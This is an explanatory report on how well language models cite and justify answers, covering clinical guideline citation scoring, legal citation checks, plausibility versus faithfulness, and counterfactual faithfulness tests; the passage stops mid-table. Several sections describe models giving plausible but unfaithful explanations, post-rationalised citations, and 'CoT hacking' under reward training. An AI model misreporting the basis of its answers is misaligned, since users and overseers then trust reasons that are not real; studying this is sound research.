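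Fourteen models answered the questions. For each question, all the models received the same guideline sections, so differences in search cannot explain the results. The models were prompted to write two or three short sentences, with a short verbatim quotation after each clinical claim.

The evaluation software splits each answer into sentences, and a language model, deepseek-v4-flash, keeps those that make a checkable clinical claim. The software then looks for a citation covering the claim and searches the cited section for the quotation, ignoring differences in formatting and allowing marked omissions. Finally, deepseek-v4-flash reads the question, the claim and the quotations that were found, and decides whether the quotations support all, part or none of the claim, or contradict it. The table shows six of the models, and every percentage is a share of the claims identified.

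| Model | Claims found | Citation present | Quotation verbatim | At least partly supported | Fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 568 | 100.0% | 99.1% | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| gpt-5.4 | 536 | 99.8% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| claude-opus-5 | 658 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 97.7% | 37.1% |
| kimi-k3 | 661 | 98.5% | 97.9% | 97.3% | 33.1% |
| claude-haiku-4.5 | 345 | 74.8% | 56.5% | 47.0% | 24.9% |
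| gpt-4.1-mini | 570 | 49.6% | 36.3% | 31.8% | 13.2% |

If scoring had stopped at the string search, claude-opus-5 and gpt-5.4 would have looked almost the same. They differ only at the last stage, where three-fifths of claude-opus-5's claims fail. The table shows the first of three runs, in which both models scored lowest. In the other two, claude-opus-5 scored about 43%, and gpt-5.4 scored 81.3% and 78.5%. The gap was 35 to 39 points in all three runs.

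The smaller claude-haiku-4.5 left a quarter of its claims without a citation, often in a closing recap, and only 69.0% of its quotations passed the verbatim check. Its percentages also cover less than half of what it wrote, because only 345 of its 792 sentences counted as claims. This was partly because it put quoted evidence in place of its own words. When the software removed the citations, many sentences became fragments, which the claim filter discards.

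The coverage check counts a citation as covering only the nearest claim sentence before it. This penalises gpt-4.1-mini, which tends to put its citations at the end of an answer. Letting each citation cover up to five preceding claims, but none before the previous citation, would raise that model's coverage from 49.6% to 86.3%. The strict rule has a practical reason, because a reader who finds five quotations at the end of a paragraph has to work out which sentence each belongs to, but it counts misplaced evidence as missing. The looser rule adds only 0.3 points for claude-opus-5, so the choice of rule does not affect the contrast with gpt-5.4.

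### What the quotations left out

Quotations very rarely contradicted the claims they accompanied, and none did in claude-opus-5's answers. The most common fault was that the claim included a detail the quotation did not mention. In one answer, claude-opus-5 advised counselling a pregnant patient about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from 12 weeks' gestation to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia. The quotation gave the drug, the dose and the purpose, but not when to start.

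Zhang and colleagues call this an unsupported addition, and it accounts for 347 of the 401 claims by claude-opus-5 whose quotation was genuine but did not fully support them. Another 40 made a recommendation stronger than the quotation did, for example by turning "may consider" into "should". Nine extended a statement to more people than the quotation covered, and five presented an association as a cause. A longer quotation can fix an unsupported addition if the guideline contains the missing detail, but it is unlikely to fix an overstated recommendation.

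Quotations fully supported 37.8% of the claims they accompanied for claude-opus-5 and 76.9% for gpt-5.4. Claim length explains only a little of this gap. Longer claims contain more details to prove, and about half of claude-opus-5's quoted claims had 35 words or more, compared with 29% of gpt-5.4's. Among claims under 25 words, 59.3% of claude-opus-5's were fully supported, compared with 81.0% of gpt-5.4's. Among the longest claims, the figures were 28.1% and 72.1%. If claude-opus-5 kept its own success rate in each length band but wrote the same mix of lengths as gpt-5.4, its overall share of fully supported claims would rise to only about 45%.

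The average lengths in the paper imply that claude-opus-5 quoted about 285 characters per claim, slightly more than gpt-5.4, which quoted about 260. But its quotations gave too little support for what its sentences asserted.

The missing evidence was often in the guideline sections that the answering model had read. In a recovery test, deepseek-v4-flash took each claim that was partly supported but included an unsupported addition, and searched those sections for passages that would prove it. Software confirmed that the passages it returned were in the text. The test succeeded for 316 of the 345 claims it tried from claude-opus-5, which raises that model's share of supported claims from 37.1% to 85.1%. The share for gpt-5.4 rises from 75.6% to 92.7%. For claude-haiku-4.5 it reaches only 38.6%, because most of its failures came at earlier stages.

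Many of claude-opus-5's claims were therefore supportable, so its score of 37.1% does not imply a hallucination rate of 62.9%. The 85.1% is less reliable than the original score because the same model found the new passages and judged whether they were sufficient, and Zhang and colleagues report no human check of those judgments. The test also can't show that the answering model took the detail from the guideline, since it might have generated its answer first and added the citations afterwards.

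The original verdicts are better validated. Two of the researchers independently labelled 70 pairs of claims and quotations without seeing the judge's decisions. They agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.853, and with the judge at 0.858 and 0.810. Both accepted all 30 claims that the judge had called fully supported. Of the 30 it had called partly supported, one researcher thought four were fully supported and the other thought five were, so the judge was slightly too strict. If it made this error equally often on claude-opus-5 and gpt-5.4, correcting for it would raise claude-opus-5's score from 37.1% to about 46% and gpt-5.4's to about 79%.

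Other judges ranked the two models in the same order but differed on the share of claims that were fully supported. Among claims with a verbatim quotation, gpt-5-mini rated 38.9% of claude-opus-5's and 76.3% of gpt-5.4's as fully supported. A stricter judge, grok-4.3, gave 29.6% and 64.1%.

### Whether full support is a fair standard

The strict standard suits the purpose of the clinical study because a busy clinician may act on the starting date for aspirin, and can't check that date against a quotation that omits it. The standard still allows for context, since the judge was instructed not to penalise a claim for details already given in the question.

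The prompt was less fair to the models, because it asked for a "SHORT verbatim passage" and the evaluation then penalized omissions. Zhang and colleagues reran the test, asking instead for a passage that "supports EVERY point the claim makes". The fully supported share rose from 37.1% to 54.0% for claude-opus-5 and from 75.6% to 88.2% for gpt-5.4, while quotations across all the models became about 27% longer. Some of the original shortfall therefore came from models following the instruction to keep the passage short. gpt-5.4 still led claude-opus-5 by 34 points, which suggests that it is better at matching its evidence to its claims under either instruction.

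A strict score also treats a claim with one unproved detail the same as a claim with no evidence. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations run by the US standards institute NIST, gives partial credit instead. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale on which full support scores 1, partial support 0.5 and no support 0. If an answer has three sentences, one with full support, one with partial support and one with no citation, its weighted recall is 1.5/3, or 0.5. Its weighted precision is 1.5/2, or 0.75, because precision counts only the two citations.

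On that scale, claude-opus-5 would score about 67% on the clinical questions and gpt-5.4 about 87%, which halves the gap. But half a point is an arbitrary value for partial support. The aspirin claim would get half a point because one date is missing, and so would a claim whose quotation proved only its least important detail. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) compared human judges with GPT-4o and found that they disagreed most about partial support. An independent person who reviewed the disputed cases agreed more often with GPT-4o than with the original human judge. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) cites CiteEval, which uses a finer scale on the grounds that yes-or-no entailment is a poor proxy for citation quality.

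Much of the difficulty comes from scoring whole sentences. *LAQuer* (Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sentence about genetically modified food, saying that consumers deserve to know what they are eating and that labels could reduce confusion. One source supports the first point and another supports the second, so a reader interested in only one point still has to go through both sources. The paper proposes a system that finds the evidence for whichever part of a sentence the reader highlights. With such a system, the clinician could see that the guideline quotation covers the aspirin dose and check the date separately.

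Evidence can also be too short to prove a claim. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, divided documents into blocks of between one and 32 sentences and had four open models cite the blocks by number. They compared only statements that cited similar amounts of text in total. When Llama-3.3-70B cited between 8 and 15 sentences, its combined score for citation recall and precision was 0.37 with single-sentence blocks and 0.67 with blocks of eight. Like the Nike sales statement without its heading, a single sentence often works as evidence only when read with the sentences around it. Some of the gain may come from the scoring, since a block of eight needs only one relevant sentence to count as a relevant citation. Even so, complete proof is harder to give in a short quotation, and the evaluation required complete proof even though the clinical prompt had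 asked for short quotations.

The strict score is worth keeping for readers who will not look beyond the quotation, as long as the share of partly supported claims appears beside it. Zhang and colleagues point out that neither score measures factuality, since the guideline itself may be out of date.

### The right case and the wrong page

Lawyers face the same problem with citations to past cases. A database search can expose an invented case, but someone has to read a real one to see whether it supports the argument. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) tested whether models could do this, using about 2,000 citations from US court opinions and 750 from legal briefs. Verma altered some of the citations in controlled ways, ranging from substituting an unrelated case (the easiest) to changing only the page number (the hardest). The model received the passage with the citation marked,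 along with the text of the cited page, and answered yes or no.

The 14 model configurations detected 93% to 100% of unrelated cases, but only 37% to 61% of wrong pages in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. The table shows four of the configurations. A false alarm is a valid citation that the model rejected.

| Model | Wrong pages caught, opinions | False alarms, opinions | Wrong pages caught, briefs | False alarms, briefs |
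|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 4.1% | 54.0% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 11.0% | 82.7% | 11.9% |
| GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning | 59.8% | 13.1% | 82.0% | 14.4% |
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 34.9% | 79.6% | 50.8% |

GPT-4o detected the most citations to wrong pages in opinions, but it also rejected a third of the valid citations there and half of those in briefs. Some apparent misses may have been correct, because a neighbouring page can happen to support the same point. Three legal analysts who checked a small sample agreed with the study's labels 84% to 88% of the time.

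The models often accepted a page because it was on the right subject. One passage quotes a ruling about Donald Trump's casinos to support the point that courts must read statements in context. Verma changed the page number from the correct 364 to 371, a page about competition among Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 accepted the citation and justified it with a sentence that is not on the page. About two-thirds of the missed errors that Verma examined came with a similar assurance that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" the point.

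This is a reason for caution about any model that judges evidence, including the one in the clinical study. The clinical judge had an easier task, though, because it read a few lines of quotation instead of a full page about the same dispute. A string search could have caught many of the legal errors without a model. When GPT-5 failed to flag a wrong page and the passage contained a direct quotation, the quoted words were absent from the cited page 92% of the time.

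Verma also tried a stricter prompt, which told the models to look for the quoted words and not to accept a page merely for being on topic. The models caught more of the wrong pages, by 10 to 28 percentage points in opinions and 7 to 36 in briefs, but false alarms also rose, by as much as 25 points. Verma concludes that the prompt made the models more suspicious in general but not more selective. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash fit this conclusion, since its false alarms in opinions tripled from 11.9% to 36.4%. Claude Opus 4.6 is an exception, because the share of wrong pages it caught in briefs rose from 54.0% to 77.3% while its false alarms rose only from 5.4% to 7.1%.

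The difference matters because most citations are valid. Suppose 50 of 1,000 citations in a set of briefs point to the wrong page. At the rates in the table, GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning would catch 41 of them and raise 137 false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6 with the stricter prompt would catch about 39 and raise about 67 false alarms, so a lawyer would have roughly 70 fewer valid citations to recheck.

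## Why a plausible explanation may be unfaithful

Even a quotation that proves a claim does not show why the model made the claim. Suppose a doctor gives a model the three-sentence trial report and asks whether the drug lowers deaths in older patients. The model answers no and quotes output A, "The drug did not reduce mortality in older patients." The quotation is accurate and convincing, but the model might have based its answer on its training data alone, without using the quoted sentence.

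Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers must measure plausibility and model faithfulness separately, and that confusing them is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, because the judge would find the stated reasons acceptable and never see the real ones. An implausible explanation would at least make the judge suspicious.

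### Three properties and their combinations

Source faithfulness is a third property, and the shared word "faithfulness" makes it easy to overlook. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) notes that many researchers mistake agreement with the input for an accurate account of the model's reasoning. The table gives four explanations a model might offer for answering no to the doctor.

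| Explanation | Does the source support it? | Is it convincing? | It is faithful to the model only if |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The drug did not reduce mortality in older patients." | Yes | Yes | the model relied on that sentence |
| "The report mentions nausea." | Yes | No | the mention of nausea led the model to say no |
| "Death rates in older patients were unchanged." | No | Yes | the model misread the report this way and answered from the misreading |
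| "Twenty participants withdrew." | No | No | the model misread "two" as "twenty" and said no for that reason |

Each explanation could be faithful or unfaithful to the model, so all eight combinations of the three properties are possible. A doctor with the report can fill in the middle columns, but the report and the explanation don't provide enough information to fill in the last one. If the third explanation is faithful to the model, it would help a developer more than an accurate quotation would, because it reveals the misreading.

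A faithful explanation can also be unconvincing because it reveals a flaw in the model. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) imagine a film review that reads "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." A classifier wrongly labels it negative because it has learned to associate the word "Iran" with negative reviews. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would make the label positive. An explanation that cited the mention of Iran would be correct about both the review and the classifier, but most people would find it unconvincing. If the explanation cited "disappointed" instead, most people would accept it and would not learn about the bias.

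Model faithfulness also comes in degrees. In the first paper, Jacovi and Goldberg reason that an explanation simplifies the process it describes, so the two must diverge for some inputs. Researchers who look for such a counterexample will find one, and they had already rejected several methods this way. Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and ask when an explanation is faithful enough to be useful. A method might be reliable for film reviews but not for question answering, or for one group of similar inputs but not another. In the doctor's case, if the model gave "no" a probability of 0.70 without the report and 0.98 with it, the quotation would point to a real influence on the answer, though not the only one.

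### What plausibility scores measure

Researchers usually measure plausibility by asking people to rate explanations, or by using an overlap score such as F1 to compare the words a model highlights with the rationales people marked.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people rated how well an AI justified its answers to factual questions, on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers had chosen each answer and told ChatGPT to write an explanation supporting it, so the explanations could not be accounts of how ChatGPT chose the answer. Responses with an explanation but no sources still averaged 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong.

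Those participants judged the justification, not the process behind it. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked participants whether an explanation helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants saw exam problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes a long reasoning trace before it answers. One group also saw the trace. Another saw an argument for the answer that a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote afterwards. Participants said the explanation helped for 83.0% of the arguments but only 56.5% of the traces. The trace may not faithfully record what R1 computed, but R1 wrote it while working towards the answer, whereas V3 had no part in producing the answer.

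The result fits Jacovi and Goldberg's advice against using human judgement to test faithfulness. They point out that anyone who could judge whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

Agreement with human-marked rationales has the same limitation, because people mark the words that they think justify an answer. If annotators mark the whole mortality sentence, a model that highlights it gets an F1 of 1.00 whether or not the sentence affected its answer. The score can also be higher when the highlight hides a mistake. Suppose the model fails to use the "not", and its answer to the doctor is that the drug lowers deaths. A highlight of the words it used might be "reduce mortality in older patients", which has an F1 of 0.71. Highlighting the whole sentence would score 1.00 and wrongly suggest that the model had taken the "not"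 into account.

A model that learns to imitate human reasons will do well on both measures. In the film review example, people rarely give the word "Iran" as a reason for calling a review negative, so a model trained on their rationales learns to highlight "disappointed" even when it based its prediction on "Iran". Raters would find the highlight sensible, and it would match what annotators marked.

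Better ratings could measure plausibility more accurately, but they would not remove this problem. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) object that most studies ignore who is rating. A patient may accept a diagnosis full of technical terms even though a doctor would see flaws in its reasoning. They also object to using a single human explanation as the standard when people can legitimately give different reasons, for example when deciding whether a post is hate speech.

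Some researchers instead test whether explanations help people perform a task. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) calls this property utility and distinguishes it from both plausibility and faithfulness. A thought experiment by Jacovi and Goldberg shows how an explanation can be useful without being faithful. A system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they would trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and reject the others, but the highlights would not show which words the model used.

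### Whether training for plausibility reduces faithfulness

In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) argue that the way companies train chatbots favours plausibility. The models learn from human writing, so their explanations resemble human ones. Companies then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards responses that people prefer. Raters can tell whether an explanation is coherent, but they cannot see what caused the answer, so they cannot directly reward an accurate explanation. If the real cause is unappealing, reporting it may lower the reward.

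The paper illustrates the danger with an invented model that predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy. The model's explanation lists the patient's white blood cell count and serotonin levels as the basis for its prediction, which reassures a physician. The model actually used the number of days since the last appointment, or the day of the week. The physician therefore accepts a prediction that a faithful explanation would have shown to be worthless. The paper offers its claim about training as a possibility and does not test it by comparing explanations before and after such training.

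Later experiments support part of the argument. *Direct preference optimisation* is a common way to train a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Wang and colleagues' survey cites work in which both this method and ordinary fine-tuning weakened faithfulness. In preference training, a reward model usually scores responses in place of a human judge. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025) describes how a model can learn to write reasoning that earns a high score without reflecting what the model did, which the paper calls "CoT hacking" (CoT stands for chain of thought). Giving the reward model information about what caused the answer helped it assign more suitable scores. This supports the idea that the problem comes from rewarding explanations without checking them against what caused the answer.

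There is less support for the broader idea that models must become less faithful as their explanations become more convincing. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, compared 75 models from 13 families and found that larger and more capable models were consistently more faithful on every measure they used. Capable models presumably also write more convincing explanations, so both qualities can improve together. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of preference training, because the models differ in many other ways.

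*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested how well other models could predict a model's behaviour with and without its explanations. The explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, so they carried information about the model's behaviour, but even the best models' explanations corrected only about a third of the wrong predictions. Faithfulness rose with size in one family of open models but showed no clear trend among commercial ones.

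Researchers can also reward faithfulness directly. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and Pérez-Ortiz (2026) used reinforcement learning to make two 8-billion-parameter models disclose the factors that affected their decisions. The models' scores on phi-CCT, a faithfulness measure, rose from near zero to as high as 0.664, and reached 0.691 on tasks not used in training. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) also reports general improvements, mainly for explanations that name a single word in classification tasks.

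The studies are hard to combine because they test faithfulness in different ways, which Wang and colleagues say explains some of the contradictions between them. On balance, Agarwal and colleagues seem right that training for approval can lower faithfulness, but the loss depends on what the training rewards, and clear explanations need not be less faithful.

### Persuading, justifying and reporting

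In their second paper, Jacovi and Goldberg go further and argue that developers should not pursue plausibility at all. People give explanations for several purposes, such as teaching, finding a fault or persuading. Persuasion serves the person who explains, but someone who asks a model for an explanation wants to understand its decision, even when the decision is correct. When the decision is wrong, a system built to persuade turns an innocent mistake into something closer to a lie. They conclude that pursuing plausibility is an ethical issue.

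They do not regard faithfulness as sufficient either. In some systems, one component highlights words in a text and a second makes a prediction from those words alone. But the first component may already have made the decision and selected words that signal it, as with "Iran" and "disappointed". Even the position of the highlights could signal the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier to predict a system's decisions on film reviews from the pattern of highlights, without the words. It was right up to 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This does not prove that the system used the pattern, but its design did not prevent it from doing so.

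Their remedy is to have the model predict from the full text first, then select a passage and check that the passage alone produces the same prediction. The system presents the passage as evidence for the prediction, without claiming that the passage caused it. The model's answer to the doctor could likewise say only that the quoted sentence supports the answer. This is true of output A, and the doctor can check it against the report, but reading the report cannot show whether the model answered no because of that sentence.

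For some purposes, supporting evidence is enough. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a student who asks for the value of 5!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 5. Even if the model had memorised the answer and never did the multiplication, writing out 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 would help the student, while saying that the answer was memorised would not.

Herrewijnen and colleagues extend this to decisions. They would treat a model's explanation as an argument for a person to evaluate, and have a medical system present the evidence for and against each diagnosis while the doctor decides. But they also say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, which seems to conflict with treating explanations as arguments. Whether it does depends on what the doctor relies on. A doctor who checks output A against the trial report and draws a conclusion from it does not need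 to know how the model reached its answer. But faithfulness matters if the doctor accepts an epilepsy prediction because the model appears to use relevant blood tests, since a model that actually uses the day of the week will fail with the next patient.

The student and the first doctor need a sound justification, and a convincing one may not be sound. An elegant derivation of the wrong number, for example, would be plausible but useless. Their needs are therefore a reason to check the argument and its sources, but little reason to optimise for approval.

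### How explanations affect reliance on wrong answers

The main practical risk of a convincing explanation is that people accept a wrong answer. Kim and colleagues tested this in a preregistered experiment in August 2024. Each of the 308 participants answered eight questions, each with two possible answers, with help from an invented AI called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's response included an explanation and whether it included links to sources, and every participant saw each combination once with a right answer and once with a wrong one.

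| Response | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When participants saw only the answer, they agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones, probably because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Adding an explanation increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, though overall accuracy still rose from 44.5% to 47.7%. Adding sources alone raised accuracy to 52.6%, although participants clicked on them only about a quarter of the time.

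People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. One response claimed that Brazil has more than two-thirds of South America's population, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, so readers usually had no such clue.

Palod and colleagues tested more kinds of explanation, with 25 people in each of five groups. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, to difficult exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. The participants had finished high school but probably could not solve the problems themselves.

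| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

People accepted wrong answers least often when they were shown arguments on both sides. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so chance could explain even the largest difference in the last column. Compared with showing nothing, reasoning traces raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. These figures do not support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that the traces make people accept answers regardless of correctness.

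*Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) provides further evidence that model-written arguments can sway people in either direction. It collected 3,000 human ratings of how plausible answers to common-sense questions were. Average ratings rose when people read a model's argument for an answer and fell when they read one against it, even though people need little help from an AI on matters of common sense.

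Easy access to the evidence may limit the effect. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims or do more research. Everyone could open two evidence documents on the same screen. Participants used wrong verdicts 35.5% of the time without an explanation, 39.5% with an explanation of the verdict, and 32.1% with an explanation of the AI's uncertainty. These differences were not statistically significant, though the study could have missed a small effect. Explanations did reduce how much people checked, as 55% to 57% of those who had one opened all the evidence, compared with 83% of those without one.

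## Testing whether an explanation reflects what the model used

To test whether the model used the sentence it quoted to the doctor, someone has to change the input and run the model again. If the model answered "no" because of the sentence about mortality, deleting or rewriting that sentence should affect the answer. Most tests of model faithfulness are versions of this experiment.

### Removing the rationale

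DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two scores for rationales. Let *m*(text) be the probability that the model gives its original answer when it reads that text. If *x* is the full text and *r* is the rationale, then

comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* without *r*)

sufficiency = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r*)

Comprehensiveness is how much the probability of the model's answer falls when researchers remove the rationale from the text. A high value suggests that the rationale mattered. Sufficiency is how much the probability falls when they keep only the rationale. A low value is better, because the model then gives its answer nearly the same probability from the rationale alone.

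Suppose a model answers "no" with a probability of 0.90 when it reads a full trial report, 0.85 when the sentence about mortality is removed, and 0.88 when it reads only that sentence. Comprehensiveness, the drop from removing the sentence, is 0.05, and sufficiency, the drop from keeping only the sentence, is 0.02. The sentence alone is almost enough to produce the answer, but removing it barely lowers the probability because the rest of the report also supports "no".

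One possible reason is that a full report usually states its main finding in the abstract, the results and the conclusion, so deleting one copy leaves the others. The model may have relied on the finding even though comprehensiveness is only 0.05. Another possibility is that the model would have given the same answer without the report, from its training or as a guess. Asking the question without the report would help to separate the two. If the probability of "no" is still 0.84, the report made little difference, and even an empty rationale would have a sufficiency of 0.06. If the probability drops to 0.50, something else in the report must be supporting the answer.

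Deletion can also produce text unlike anything in the model's training data. If the rationale is "did not reduce", deleting it leaves "The drug mortality in older patients", and the probability may fall because the sentence is ungrammatical. Deleting only "not" leaves a grammatical sentence with the opposite meaning, so it tests the effect of contrary evidence rather than missing evidence.

DeYoung and colleagues made random deletions for comparison, which partly controls for such damage. They also tested methods that score every word's importance, by deleting from 1% to 50% of the words, most important first, and averaging the effects. The table shows some results for a film review classifier. Attention weights are numbers inside the model that determine how much each word contributes to the next step of processing. LIME alters the input many times and fits a simple model to the changes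 in the prediction.

| How the words were ranked | Agreement with human highlights | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| At random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention weights matched human highlights more closely, but deleting the words that LIME ranked highly changed the prediction more. A comparison based only on human highlights would have favoured the less faithful method. LIME has an advantage in this test, though, because it chooses words by altering the input, which is also how the test scores them. The classifier is old, and DeYoung and colleagues say that how to measure faithfulness is an open question.

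### Citations for answers the model already had

A model that knows the capital of Germany can write "Berlin" from memory and then cite a retrieved page that contains the same answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalisation. Under the paper's definition, a citation is faithful only if the model received the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. Systems that write the answer before searching for supporting documents cannot meet this definition.

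The researchers tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer with citations. They gave it real search questions, each with five Wikipedia passages. From each answer they took a short statement that the model had supported with a citation, usually two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin" in answer to a question about the largest penguin. They added those words to the end of a different passage and ran the model again. Adding "Emperor penguin" to a passage does not make it evidence of which penguin is the largest, so they took a citation to that passage as a sign that the model was matching words.

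The model repeated the original statement in 63% to 70% of the reruns. When the researchers had altered a randomly chosen passage, the model cited it for the statement in 116 of 936 cases (12%). The share was 57% for passages that the model had predicted to be relevant but never cited, and 55% for passages it had cited for other information. Command R+ predicts which passages are relevant before it answers, which may be why it did not cite most of the random ones.

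The 57% is the rate at which the model cited passages that researchers had altered to mislead it, although the paper's abstract presents it as the share of citations that lack faithfulness. The share among ordinary citations could be much lower or higher. Some of the planted words may also have looked like real evidence. For example, a reader might take "Emperor penguin" at the end of a passage about penguin sizes as the answer to the question. The test also assumes that the altered passage does not change how the model arrives at its answer, and Wallat and colleagues say that checking this would require examining the model's internal states. The experiment does show that this model often cited a passage because it contained the right words.

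Wallat and colleagues describe a more direct test, changing the relevant fact in the cited document, but they did not run it. If the page now gives the capital as Bonn, and the model still answers "Berlin" and cites the page, the citation does not show where the answer came from. In the doctor's case, the test would change "did not reduce" to "reduced". If the model switches its answer to yes, it must have used the sentence. If it still answers no, it relied on something else this time, although the original sentence may have contributed to the original answer.

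### Letting the model choose the edit

The ERASER scores require probabilities, which many commercial interfaces do not provide. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, devised tests that need only the model's answers. In one, they tell the model to redact the words needed to answer the question. They then give the redacted text to the same model in a new session, where it may answer "unknown". If the model still gives its original answer, it did not need the words it had redacted. They use a new session because a model that can see its earlier messages may give an answer that fits them.

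The same procedure works for a counterfactual explanation, in which the model edits the input so that its own answer would change. In one example, Llama 2 rejected a job applicant with a biology degree. When asked for a small edit that would reverse the decision, it changed the degree to computer science. It accepted the edited CV in a new session, so the explanation passed.

Madsen and colleagues applied these tests to models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families and found that no kind of explanation was reliable across models and tasks. On film reviews, counterfactuals worked best for Llama 2, lists of important words for Mistral, and redactions for the larger Falcon model. These models are now obsolete, but later researchers have built on the method. Its main weakness is that drastic edits pass easily. A model that redacted the entire text would get a perfect score, although none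 of the tested models did this. The edited CV also shows only that a computer science degree was enough to reverse the decision. The applicant's lack of work experience may have counted just as much against them.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, therefore measured the size of the edit as well as its effect. They used simple prediction tasks with two to four features, such as a person's age and education, and recorded each model's answer for every combination of values, which gave them the smallest edit that would change each answer. If a model predicts heart disease at a blood pressure of 135 and changes its prediction at 128, a doctor learns little from the explanation "I would have predicted low risk at 110". The explanation "I would have predicted low risk at 133" sounds more informative but is false.

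Seven models made some edits that were larger than necessary and others that failed to change the prediction. When the researchers set no limit on the size of the edit, 97% of edits to the income data changed the prediction as intended, but many were far larger than necessary. When the researchers asked OpenAI's o3 to change the details of a house so that the model would predict a price above $1.5 million, it chose the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time. When they asked for the smallest edit that would work, only 36% of edits to the income data changed the prediction. Across all three datasets, the models found the smallest working edit in 3% of cases without that instruction and 15% with it.

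Unstable predictions do not explain the failures. In a test of Llama 3.3 70B with 50 versions of the income question, 91% of the edits that had originally failed also failed under every version. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) also reports that models' predictions are often inconsistent with their own counterfactual explanations.

A later study, *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026), found that larger models did better. It tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with between 1 billion and more than 70 billion parameters. With each doubling in size, the share of edits that changed the model's own prediction rose by 12 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues had found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success. The two findings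 could both be right if most of the improvement happens among small models, since the smallest model in the 2025 study had 27 billion parameters. The 2026 study also measured how much of the original text an edit preserved, but the smallest edit that would have worked was not known.

Kalyvas and colleagues also tried a prompt that had the model identify its reasons before editing the text. The edits then overlapped more with the words that people had highlighted as evidence, but the explanations were less faithful, because the edits changed the model's prediction less often.

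### Planting an influence

The edits so far concern parts of the input that the explanation names, so they can miss a cause that it leaves out. Counterfactual tests of free-text explanations look for such omissions. Researchers insert a word or a hint into the input, check whether the answer changes, and then check whether the explanation mentions the insertion.

Cheah and colleagues give an example in which a model reads that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and must say whether Jordan wanted to help or to take credit. The model answers that Jordan wanted to help. When the researchers insert one word, so that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, the model changes its answer to say that Jordan wanted to take credit. If the model's explanation doesn't mention the secrecy, it leaves out the one thing known to have changed the answer.

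A fair score also has to penalise explanations that mention influences which had no effect. Imagine 100 insertions with these results:

| | Explanation mentions the insertion | Explanation does not mention it |
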